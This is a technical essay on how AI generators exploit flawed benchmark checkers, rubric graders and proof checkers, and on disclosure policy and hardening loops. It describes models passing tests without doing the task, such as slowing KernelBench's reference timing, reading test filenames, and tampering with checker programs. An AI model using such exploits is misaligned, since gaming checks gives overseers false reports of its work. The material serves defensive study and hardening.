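The owner of a private grader can avoid this handicap by testing with the source code. By the same formula, publishing the code then makes the grader safer only if outsiders do enough extra testing. Anderson cites an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With $\lambda = 5$, an owner who has already done 1,000 hours of testing would need more than 4,000 hours from outsiders to offset the help that attackers get. A popular harness might attract that much testing, but a small benchmark probably won't.

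Anderson's result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that testers find them at random, and that someone repairs each bug as soon as a tester finds it. He expects real systems to break these assumptions, and he is mainly interested in what happens when they do.

Repairs are often late. In an example that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time users reported them. Reinforcement learning makes the delay worse, because a generator that finds a flaw keeps exploiting it without alerting the owner. Its exploits help the owner fix the checker only if the owner inspects accepted answers.

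Bugs may also be related, as they were in the bank processors, where the first published attacks led to many others. Related bugs can help defenders too. When most reported vulnerabilities involved the same kind of memory error, software makers developed tools against the whole class. Testers also differ in motivation, and Anderson thinks hostile testers are much more effective than evaluators paid by the vendor. After Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, students in Germany who could no longer get it legally worked hard to break the encryption.

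Anderson also discusses the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument against disclosure. If a system has very many unrelated bugs, repairing one hardly makes it safer, while publishing that bug makes every unrepaired copy trivial to attack. This is a serious concern for a benchmark that hundreds of teams have downloaded and few update. It matters much less for a grader with only one copy, because the owner can repair it before announcing the bug. But in Anderson's experience, vendors may do little without the threat of publication, and one spent an entire grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

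Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes a 2004 article of the same name by Swire, a law professor. His model of disclosure has two variables, how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He names the four combinations after typical settings. The table adds an example of each for checkers.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
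| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a trick that every testing manual explains | Open source: a flaw that most users of a harness have already repaired, with advice for the rest |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the seed of a run in progress | Information sharing: an unrepaired flaw in a harness that many teams use |

In his 2001 paper, Swire compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but not someone who has already walked around it or heard about it from a friend. Secrecy therefore works badly when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. This applies to a generator in training, which makes many attempts and carries what it learns into every copy of the finished model. A generator that gets one attempt in an offline evaluation is more like the first trespasser. Swire adds that a defender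 can move the pits between attacks, which makes a map of the old ones useless, and a new seed has the same effect.

A flaw is also hard to keep secret when many defenders need to know about it. Swire doubted that Microsoft could tell everyone responsible for patching its Outlook email program about a flaw without hackers finding out. The maintainers of a public harness have the same problem, because anyone can compare the repaired code with the old version and see what was fixed.

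Disclosure helps attackers in practice. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on software vulnerabilities after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it increased the risk of a first attack after the report. Judging whether disclosure did more harm than good would also require counting the repairs it prompted.

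Leaving out the details of a flaw may not be much protection. In an exchange on the blog of the security specialist Adam Shostack (2004), Swire considered the suggestion that an attacker needs only enough information to get started and can work out the rest by repeated attempts. He conceded that, to the extent that this is true, there is less reason to withhold information. A capable generator is this kind of attacker, so an author who names a class of flaw but withholds the working exploit may delay the generator only briefly.

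Some writers on AI safety have considered much broader restrictions, partly because of Anthropic's experiment with documents about reward hacking. They suggest keeping *threat models*, descriptions of how an AI system might cause harm, off the public internet and sending them privately to people who can act on them. A milder version would restrict only threat models that are especially dangerous, or new and hard to think of. Websites could also show sensitive posts only to logged-in readers.

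Critics reply that researchers outside the main organizations would lose access to the threats they want to study, and authors would lose the corrections they get from public discussion. They also point out that the experiment used an unrealistic amount of text and that the effect was weaker after post-training. These replies are less reassuring about a write-up of a specific flaw, because a single document may contain everything a generator needs to exploit it.

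The owner of a checker can usually repair a specific flaw, and the exploit in the write-up then no longer works on that checker. There is no equivalent repair for a general warning that models might deceive their developers. The owner can fix the flaw, recheck the results it may have affected, and ask known users to update. A public write-up can then list the affected versions and explain how maintainers can test their own copies. If nobody knows how to repair a flaw in a rubric grader, publishing a working exploit helps defenders less, but people who rely on the grader's scores still need to know which ones to distrust.

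## Finding and patching exploits, and testing the result

An owner who assumes the generator has learned the checker's flaws has to find as many as possible before the generator exploits them. People have mostly done this by hand, repairing one checker at a time after someone reported an exploit. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues automated the work with a *hacker-fixer loop*, in which one language model attacks a checker, another patches it, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass.

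### An audit of existing checkers

The team began with 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at a command line. They gave three models each task's description and told them to pass the checker without doing the task. The models could not see the checker's code. They passed in 4,848 attempts, and another model judged 3,632 of these to be exploits. The exploits covered 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no mistakes in the judgments.

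The count of exploitable tasks is less certain than the count of exploits. In October 2026, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by an overlapping team, reported 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860 for an audit with the same numbers of passing attempts and exploits as the June paper's. The two papers agree on the 238 exploitable tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. They differ on the Terminal Bench family, whose collections overlap, so the researchers probably merged duplicates differently. Bercovich and colleagues count 331 exploitable tasks in their collection of 3,632 transcripts.

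Many of the exploits were simple. One task asked for a script that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports their health. The names of the test files included words such as "healthy" and "failing", and an agent wrote a script that looked only at the names. Another task required a virtual display with three resolutions, and agents found three independent ways to fake one, so patching any one of them would have left the other two.

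### How the loop works

A *solver* model first attempts the unmodified task up to four times. If it never succeeds, the team excludes the task, because the solver's later failures would say nothing about whether a patch had blocked honest work. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Attack.** The attacker gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. After a failure, it receives a summary of what it tried and the checker's output. If all three attempts fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust.
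2. **Patch.** The fixer receives the task description, the checker's code and a record of the exploit, and edits a copy of the checker. It can also report that the supposed exploit was an honest solution.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task with the patched checker. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer the record of the failure for another try.

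The loop stops after ten rounds if the attacker is still succeeding.

Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer, then tested the patched checkers against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. To make up for the weaker attacker, they let it read the checker's code in the first eight rounds. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics processors, shows why this helps. Its checker calculates speed-up by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. An attacker with access to this code raised its score by slowing down the reference, and earned a reported speed-up of more than 93,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro never found this exploit in 49 attempts without the code.

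The loop also has a shared pool of patches. Every KernelBench task uses the same scoring code, so without a pool, each of the 100 fixers would have to repair the same flaw separately. A fixer adds a patch to the pool if it would help other tasks, and the other fixers import it. A task that receives new patches skips the attack for that round, but it can't skip two attacks in a row. Fixers for 45 of the 100 KernelBench tasks added a total of 171 changes to the pool. The final checker for the first task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none of its own.

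### Attack success and legitimate passes

For the final tests, the team gave some attackers *hints*, which were descriptions of published exploits with example code. For KernelBench, they collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and made about nine attempts with each. For Terminal Bench, they tried each of eight strategies once on each of 77 tasks. None of these attackers could read the checker's code.

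| Benchmark | Tested with | Attack success with hints | Attack success without hints | Legitimate pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% → 0% | 61% → 0% | 90% → 92% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench results are narrow. The team tested only one task, reasoning that all the tasks share a checker. They counted an attack as a success only if the reported speed-up was at least 12, so an exploit that made a program appear twice as fast would count as blocked, although training that rewards speed would still reinforce it. They also collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the checker, arguing that an attacker who can't see the code and gets no verdict would submit the same thing each time. But a generator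 in training gets verdicts and can adapt to them.

Hardening was much less successful on Terminal Bench, whose tasks have their own tests. After hardening, at least one of the eight published exploits still worked on 92% of the tasks. All eight tamper with programs that the checker relies on, which is possible because the agent and the checker use the same machine. The most effective exploit succeeded in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% afterwards.

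The patches also reduced the share of honest work that was accepted by 11 percentage points. In one task, the agent had to repair a faulty statistical program, and a fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. The comparison caught submissions in which the agent only pretended to have finished the calculation, but it also rejected honest ones in which the agent had modified the formula for a good reason.

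### Patches that rejected every honest solution

The 98% legitimate pass rate on KernelBench comes from a checker that the team had to correct after the loop finished. To save resources, they had validated the patches with the benchmark's reference solution instead of a solver model. The reference solution doesn't use the standard method of submitting custom code for a graphics processor, which the task instructions demonstrate. The fixers' patches blocked this method along with the exploits, and validation didn't reveal the problem, so the loop's final checker rejected every honest solution in the test.

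The team showed the fixer one honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks, which restored the legitimate pass rate without letting any of the test attacks through. But when the team applied the same change to earlier versions, the one from round 5 was very vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate without hints, which had been 2% after round 2, rose to 61%. With hints, it rose from 17% to 41%.

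Before the relaxation, attacks on the round 5 checker succeeded 0% of the time without hints and 5% with them, but the checker also rejected every honest solution. Its protection against Gemini must have depended largely on the checks that rejected those solutions. The other patches did not stop the attacks by themselves until round 8. An owner therefore has to measure the attack success rate and the legitimate pass rate on the same version of the checker.

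Later rounds can also undo good repairs. In round 11, a fixer happened to test its patch on an honest solution and noticed the problem. It narrowed the patch, which brought Gemini's legitimate pass rate to 94%. The next import from the shared pool overwrote the correction, and the rate fell back to zero. Rerunning every saved exploit and honest solution after each change would have caught the regression.

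### Source access and the shared pool

Zhong and colleagues repeated the KernelBench run with the loop's attacker denied source access, with the pool removed, and with both changes together. The table gives the attack success rates against each final checker.

| Loop's attacker reads the code | Shared pool | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without | Opus 4.7, with hints | Opus 4.7, without |
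|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | No hardening | 62% | 76% | 44% | 61% |
| No | No | 52% | 20% | 44% | 61% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Yes | No | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without either measure, the loop's attacker had no new exploits to try by the second round. The loop labelled the task robust only because this one weak attacker had failed three times. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded exactly as often as before any hardening.

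On Terminal Bench, hardening with the pool but without source access may have made the checkers worse. The success rate of published exploits rose from 52% to 56%, or from 43% to 51% counting only attempts that a judge confirmed as exploits. The team's explanation is that the attacker never found exploits of the published kind, so the fixers left those flaws open, and their patches added scripts that such exploits could use.

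### What the hints say about published knowledge

Comparing attacks with and without hints does not give a consistent measure of how much published knowledge helps an attacker. On the original Terminal Bench, hints raised Gemini's success rate from 39% to 50%, but on the original KernelBench, both models did worse with hints than without.

The likely reason is that a hint can distract an attacker as well as help it. Each KernelBench attacker with a hint received a single strategy, while an attacker without one could choose whatever looked easiest. Some of the published strategies rely on the mathematics of particular problems and may not help much with others.

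The attackers without hints may also have known the exploits already. Most of the public reports on KernelBench date from 2025, so they could have been in the training text of a model released in 2026. The test would then measure only the effect of a reminder, which is weak evidence about a generator that has never seen the write-up. A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text older than the write-up, and would give the group without hints an irrelevant text of the same length.

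The October study put all eight Terminal Bench exploits into one prompt, so the attacker could choose among them. On the original checkers, this raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 from 70% to 95% and that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 44% to 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23% of attempts with or without the exploits. Published exploits may therefore help a model more if it has the skill to adapt them.

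After hardening, attackers with hints still succeeded more than twice as often as those without in the June study, but less often in the October study, where Opus 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts with hints and 12% without. The October team had moved the checker to a separate machine before they began patching, which removed the condition that all eight exploits need. Without this step, Opus 5 with hints still succeeded in 82% of attempts after the full loop. Moving the checker evidently did more to make the write-ups obsolete than many rounds of patches.

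### What zero successes can show

An attack success rate of 0% in a test is compatible with a higher true rate. As with random tests, $n$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$ will all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 133 attempts with hints on KernelBench, the limit is about 2.2%. For the 49 attempts without hints, it is about 6%.

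The 133 attempts came from only 15 strategies, so they are not independent. If a patch blocks one attempt with a strategy, it will probably block the others too. At the extreme, if all attempts with the same strategy succeed or fail together, the test contains 15 independent results and the limit rises to 18%. The true limit lies in between, and it applies only to strategies like those in the sample.

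Even a 2% acceptance rate for exploits would be a serious problem in reinforcement learning. In a run of a million answers, a generator that tried an exploit in only 1% of them would make 10,000 attempts and be rewarded for about 200. An average of 2% could also mean either that every exploit works occasionally or that one in 50 works every time, and training would soon concentrate on an exploit that works every time.

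### Attackers who can read the checker

The June tests did not include an attacker who knows the checker's code, the kind Kerckhoffs's principle is about. The loop's own attacker had the code, and on KernelBench it was still finding new exploits in the last round, long after the test attackers had stopped succeeding.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* includes this missing test. The team first separated the checker from the agent. They ran a reference solution, recorded which files it changed, and copied only files of that kind to a fresh machine for grading. They then ran up to 15 rounds of the loop, with weaker models from the GPT-5.6 family as attacker and fixer. The table shows the results of Claude Opus 5's attacks on the checkers in their original form, after separation, and after the loop.

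| What Opus 5 received | Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | SETA (155 tasks) | KernelBench (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 70% → 30% → 12% | 90% → 63% → 35% | 93% → 3% → 0% |
| Known exploits | 95% → 18% → 5% | 99% → 39% → 16% | 68% → 4% → 0% |
| The checker's code | 99% → 96% → 63% | 99% → 95% → 74% | 98% → 93% → 81% |
| Instructions to solve the task honestly | 93% → 94% → 91% | 95% → 96% → 90% | 99% → 100% → 98% |

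On KernelBench, an attacker without the checkers' code never succeeded against the hardened checkers, while one with the code succeeded four times out of five. Almost all of these checkers' protection against Opus 5 therefore depends on keeping their code secret. The gap is smaller on Terminal Bench and SETA, but an attacker with the code usually succeeds on all three.

More rounds helped, with diminishing returns. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5's success rate with the code fell from 96% to 77% in the first two rounds, and from 67% to 63% in the last five. Even if the final pace held, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds. The recorded model costs were low, at about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, so an owner could afford many more rounds if the extra rounds kept helping.

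Patching repeatedly also worked better than patching once. The team collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated checker and repaired them all in a single patch, using the same checks on honest solutions. The informed attacker still succeeded 83% of the time. The single patch used much less computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from attacking each new version.

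Three checks kept the patches from rejecting honest work. A model reviewed each patch for changes to what the task requires, the loop replayed known honest solutions, and a solver attempted the task from scratch. Without these checks, Opus 5's legitimate pass rate on Terminal Bench fell to 71%. In one image-classification task, a patch passed all 11 replays but failed the solver's new attempt, which used a file that the patch had blocked. The fixer then added the file to the permitted list and kept the rest of the patch.

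The loop's "robust" label was still unreliable. In one KernelBench task, the fixer blocked five exploits in a row, including one that computed a correct answer once and reused it in the timed runs. The loop's attacker then failed three times, but Opus 5 later found an exploit that did the real work on a part of the computer that the timer didn't measure.

The researchers also report that, after hardening, all three exploit attempts failed on 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally exploit without extra information. By the formula above, three failures on a task are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% on that task.

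### Designs that patches could not save

BenchJack, the auditing tool that Wang and colleagues built around their eight classes of flaw, turns the flaws it finds into an exploit and runs that exploit through the benchmark's official scoring procedure. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of the ten, its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Any one of the most damaging flaws was enough to exploit every task. These often came from poor separation between the agent and the checker, or from relying on output that the agent could alter.

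When a coding agent patched the benchmarks, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then attacked the patched versions and often found new exploits. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already had strong isolation and structured output. Three rounds of patching reduced the share to below 10% on these four, and to zero on two of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench remained highly exploitable after the first patch. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses in these two benchmarks come from design choices that a code patch can't undo.

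Replaying an old exploit is therefore a poor test of a repair. BenchJack's figures for the four better benchmarks also need an independent check. The same coding agent, Claude Code, produced both the attacks and the patches, so it may have missed the same exploits in both roles.

### Learned graders

A model that grades answers against a rubric has no short list of checks to patch, so the obvious remedy is a stronger grading model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training the same generator with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, without telling the generator to cheat. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of rubric criteria newly credited by the training grader that all three models on their reference panel rejected.

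With the weak grader, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The strong grader made about one seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds. Because the panel had to be unanimous, the real shares of wrong credits may be higher. Each training setup ran only once.

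Using a strong grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. After a model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer.

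If part of a task has an exact answer, the checker's owner can check that part by exact comparison instead of using a grading model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkers for an assistant that manages email, calendars and other apps, using 450 runs that people had labelled. When a model alone judged the runs, only 53% of those it accepted were successful. The figure was 99% for a checker that compared identifiers and the order of actions exactly and used a model only for flexible text. These figures come from a fixed set of runs, so a generator trained against the second checker might still find cases that the checker gets wrong.

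### When honest and dishonest work look the same

Some flaws cannot be fixed in the checker. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. Inside the task's container, the checker has no access to the underlying disk, so it cannot distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such a task needs a different evaluation system.

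The limit applies to any checker. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that honest work and the exploit give to any set of observations (statisticians call this the total variation distance). Then

$$|P(\text{accept} \mid \text{honest}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{exploit})| \le d$$

If honest and dishonest work leave identical evidence, $d$ is zero and the checker must accept both at the same rate. A patch that blocks every exploit would then also reject every honest solution, even with a stronger grading model.

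The owner has to make the checker collect more evidence or change the task. For the deletion task, the checker could record writes to the disk from outside the container. In another audited task, the agent was supposed to find suspicious network addresses by capturing traffic, but it read them in the program's source code, and the final report would be the same either way. The owner could remove the addresses from the source code or accept any method that finds them. If neither change is practical, the owner should drop the task from training and from the reported score.

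### An acceptance procedure

Before relying on a hardened checker, an owner can take the following steps:

1. **Review the task.** Confirm that the instructions state everything the checker requires and that honest and dishonest work leave different evidence. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, had experienced software engineers review every task twice, once for its design and once to compare the instructions with the checker.
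2. **Collect honest solutions.** Include different methods, from several models and from people if possible. Keep some of them away from the fixer. One reference solution is too few, as KernelBench showed.
3. **Separate, then patch.** Put the checker where the submission can't change it, then run the loop with an attacker that reads the code. After every patch, rerun all earlier exploits and honest solutions.
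4. **Freeze the version and attack it again.** Use models that took no part in the patching, including the strongest available. Give some of them only the task, some the published exploits, and some both the exploits and the checker's code. Let them adapt to the verdicts if the generator will be able to.
5. **Set the limit before counting.** To show at 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 0.1%, the owner needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Repeating a few strategies won't do, so report the number of strategies and tasks as well. After any success, repair the flaw and start the count again, because the earlier failures concerned a different checker.
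6. **Measure the legitimate pass rate on the same version.** If the new checker accepts 300 independent honest solutions that the old one accepted, it probably rejects less than 1% of such work. Have a person read every rejection.
7. **Decide what the checker may be used for.** Judge the checker by its result against informed attackers. The hardened benchmarks in the October study would fail at almost any reasonable limit. An owner might still use such a checker for an offline evaluation in which people read the accepted submissions, but should not use it unsupervised as a reward.
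8. **Keep checking accepted work.** Read a random sample and every implausibly good result. Zeng and colleagues describe an exploit that made a function appear 194 times faster when their own reference solution managed 38. Repeat the attacks whenever the scoring code changes, someone publishes a relevant flaw, or a more capable generator comes into use.

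## What happened to openly published proof checkers in 2026

Most of the hardened benchmarks in the October study failed once an attacker could read their code. Proof checkers have always had to work under that condition, so if open design can protect any checker, it should protect them. Their developers publish the source code and a record of past bugs, and a generator can read both before it submits anything.

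A proof checker has several advantages over a test suite or a rubric. Every proof has to pass through the kernel, so reviewers know which code matters. The kernel's task is also precisely defined. In Lean, the statement False should have no proof, so anyone who gets the kernel to accept one has indisputably found a flaw. And because a proof is a file, people can recheck it with a different kernel, or years later with a repaired one.

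Formal proofs are often too long for a reviewer to read, so only a proof checker can check them. For example, Anthropic has announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines of Lean, as the security company Trail of Bits notes in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

### The position in March

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in Lean and in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. He gave the model tips from experts and earlier soundness bugs to learn from. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

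The model's failure to find anything in Lean is only weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sounder than Rocq's. The tips for Rocq were more precise, which may have made its bugs easier to find. A fair comparison would need equally precise tips for both systems, and a run without any tips would show how much they contributed. Lean's developers also listed five soundness bugs among the fixes in their August release, so the model missed some unless all five entered the code after March.

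Also in March, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that an exploit of one kernel fails in another. A kernel accepts a proof only if it accepts every step, and an exploit contains at least one invalid step that gets through because of a bug in a particular program. A kernel written by other people in another language probably won't have the same bug, so it will reject that step. Placing a second exploit, written for the second kernel, beside the first in the proof doesn't help, because each kernel will reject the step meant for the other. The attacker needs an invalid step that both kernels accept.

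Lean users can apply this argument with *comparator*, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the official kernel and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one. It can also pass the proof to *nanoda*, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, but the example configuration in Lean's package index has this step switched off.

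### July

On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for the soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a hostile program make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference, such a program already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect people who used comparator.

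Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have believed this for almost a century, but nobody has proved it. Kumar's proof had no gaps marked for later completion, and both Lean and a copy of nanoda about a week old accepted it.

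On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported a bug in the official kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour later (de Moura, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*) and published a new release the same day.

The proof had exploited two unrelated bugs, both missing checks. In one unusual kind of definition, the official kernel lost track of some of the contents and never checked them. Nanoda did check that part, but the old copy accepted a label elsewhere without verifying it. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel didn't check. Comparator's isolation didn't stop the proof, because the invalid step was in the proof itself and survived the export.

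Users were unlikely to run into the problem by accident, because Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, would have caught the error. The proof had to use a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, and nanoda's repair was already public. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel repair, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

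Pretraining filtering would have done little under either explanation. Chen's report was only a few days old when Kumar published, too recent to be in a model's training text, so a model that knew of it must have looked it up. If the model found the nanoda bug unaided, it didn't rely on a write-up that filtering could have removed. Hiding the report would also have made it harder for nanoda's users to learn that they needed to update, and the exploit could fool only those with old copies.

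### How much a second checker adds

The events of July weakened de Moura's argument but did not refute it. Fooling both kernels took two bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. The protection from a second checker depends on how often both checkers have a usable bug at the same time.

Suppose that the official kernel has a usable, unpatched bug 10% of the time and the user's copy of the independent checker has one 20% of the time. If the two are independent, both have one

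$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

or 2% of the time. If one proof can carry both exploits, as Kumar's did, both checkers can be fooled during that 2%, which is about 7 days a year. With only the official kernel, it would be about 37 days.

A bug in each checker doesn't always let an invalid proof pass both. The July bugs did because the official kernel left an expression unchecked, so the proof could put anything there, including something that exploited the other checker. This is why the Lean Language Reference warns that the bug could be paired with other bugs in external checkers. If the official kernel had misapplied one rule and nanoda another, there might have been no invalid step that both accepted. For independent bugs, an attacker's chance of success is therefore at most 2%.

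The figure is also a share of time, not the chance that any particular proof is false. Someone who wants to win a prize with a bad proof can hold it until both checkers are vulnerable. A generator in training submits proofs continuously, including on those seven days.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the two checkers' bugs are independent. If the official kernel had a usable bug only when the other checker did too, both would be vulnerable 10% of the time, and the second checker would add nothing. Shared code can cause this kind of overlap. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a Lean kernel written in Lean so that its developers can prove theorems about the kernel's code. That work had already uncovered one soundness bug. But lean4lean's code for handling the definitions involved in the Collatz proof was ported from the official kernel and had the same bug as the original.

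Checkers can also make the same mistakes without an obvious common origin. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, runs each of them on valid proofs and on 97 invalid ones. In late November 2026, it listed 36 checkers, in languages that included COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Nine of them accepted at least one invalid proof. One of these, nanoclo, accepted two, and lazylean, which is written in a different language, accepted the same two and one more. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number in common would be

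$$97 \times \frac{2}{97} \times \frac{3}{97} \approx 0.06$$

The likely reason is that some parts of Lean's logic are hard to implement, and different programmers get the same parts wrong. The arena's tests concentrate on those parts, so two checkers would probably fail together less often on an arbitrary proof than they do on the tests, though an attacker would target the same parts.

The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the arena counts any failure to process a proof as a rejection, so nanoda's result is a little less informative than it looks, though a crash still doesn't let a false proof through.

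Running extra checkers takes little computation. In the arena's measurements, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, while nanoda took 16 minutes and the fastest checker took about one. Someone who runs several should choose ones that share as little code as possible, and shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if the checkers failed independently.

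### A contradiction from outside the kernel

In September, Trail of Bits published a few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked as correct. The company had found the underlying flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. The flaw was not in the kernel's rules.

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so a function can have both a logical definition and a faster compiled version. For one function that handles text, the two gave different results on an extreme input. A user could prove one result with Lean's ordinary evaluator and a different one with the compiled version, and then use the contradiction to prove any statement.

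A user can expose this "proof" by having Lean list its *axioms*, the statements it assumes without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. A proof that relies on a compiled calculation has an extra one, which appeared in the list for Trail of Bits' example. The editor's check marks don't reveal the extra axiom, because they mean only that the theorem follows from whatever the file and its imports assume. Comparator can't check proofs that depend on the compiler, so it wouldn't accept this one.

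The table shows how the three flaws would have fared before their repair.

| Method of checking | Bug found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Collatz disproof | Compiled function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Comparator, official kernel only | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Comparator with an out-of-date nanoda | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Comparator with a current nanoda | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

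An automated grader that relies on Lean's ordinary output would have been open to all three. Its owner could have fixed this with the validation procedure that Lean's developers had already published. Some legitimate proofs would take too long without compiled calculation, so an owner who bans it must either reject some legitimate work or decide which tools may rely on the compiler. The Lean Language Reference describes specific uses of compiled calculation inside honest tactics as generally trustworthy, but says that proofs must avoid it if an external checker is to check them.

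### How much belongs in the kernel

The Collatz episode also revived an old argument about what a kernel should contain. Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog Machine Logic. He complained that systems like Lean put too much complicated machinery in the part that everyone has to trust. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

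Lean's kernel has built-in rules for *inductive types*, which define objects by how they are built, and for evaluating recursive functions on them. Other systems construct these types and functions outside the kernel, from simpler rules. HOL Light, a proof assistant in the same tradition as Isabelle, does this with a kernel of only about 500 lines. A mistake in the code that constructs its recursive functions can't produce a false theorem, just as a bug in a Lean tactic can't.

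Lean's repairs give this criticism some support. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes made to the kernel after the July bugs. At least four concern inductive types. They include fixes for the Collatz bug and another soundness bug, neither of which could have occurred in a kernel without machinery for inductive types.

One reply is that Lean's kernel needs more than very simple rules because Lean keeps each proof as an object that other programs can read, and keeps recursive functions in a form that it can run. With only very simple rules, these objects could become enormous and slow to check. Paulson thinks stored proofs are the reason people feel they must put everything in the kernel, and he doubts that they must. But nanoda can recheck Lean's work only because the proofs are stored. A system that discards each step after checking it leaves much less for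 an independent checker to examine.

Defenders of larger kernels also point out that some program has to carry out the logic, whether inside the kernel or outside it. Isabelle and HOL Light rely on the type system of the programming language they are written in to stop other code from forging theorems, and that type system could have bugs too. This is a fair point about the total amount of trusted software, although many more people use and test a programming language than a proof kernel.

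A developer can also keep the large kernel and prove that it is correct. *Lean4Lean* reports such proofs for parts of a Lean kernel. The port of the Collatz bug shows that a bug can remain in the parts the proofs don't yet cover. Smaller kernels and verified kernels both take years to develop, so neither would have helped on 28 July.

### Repairs after July

Lean's developers followed the Collatz repair with a broader search. Of the twelve kernel changes in the August release, five fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and the rest were precautions or other tightening. Only two of the five bugs could get past comparator when it used just the official kernel. One precaution made the official kernel check the same kind of label that nanoda had failed to check.

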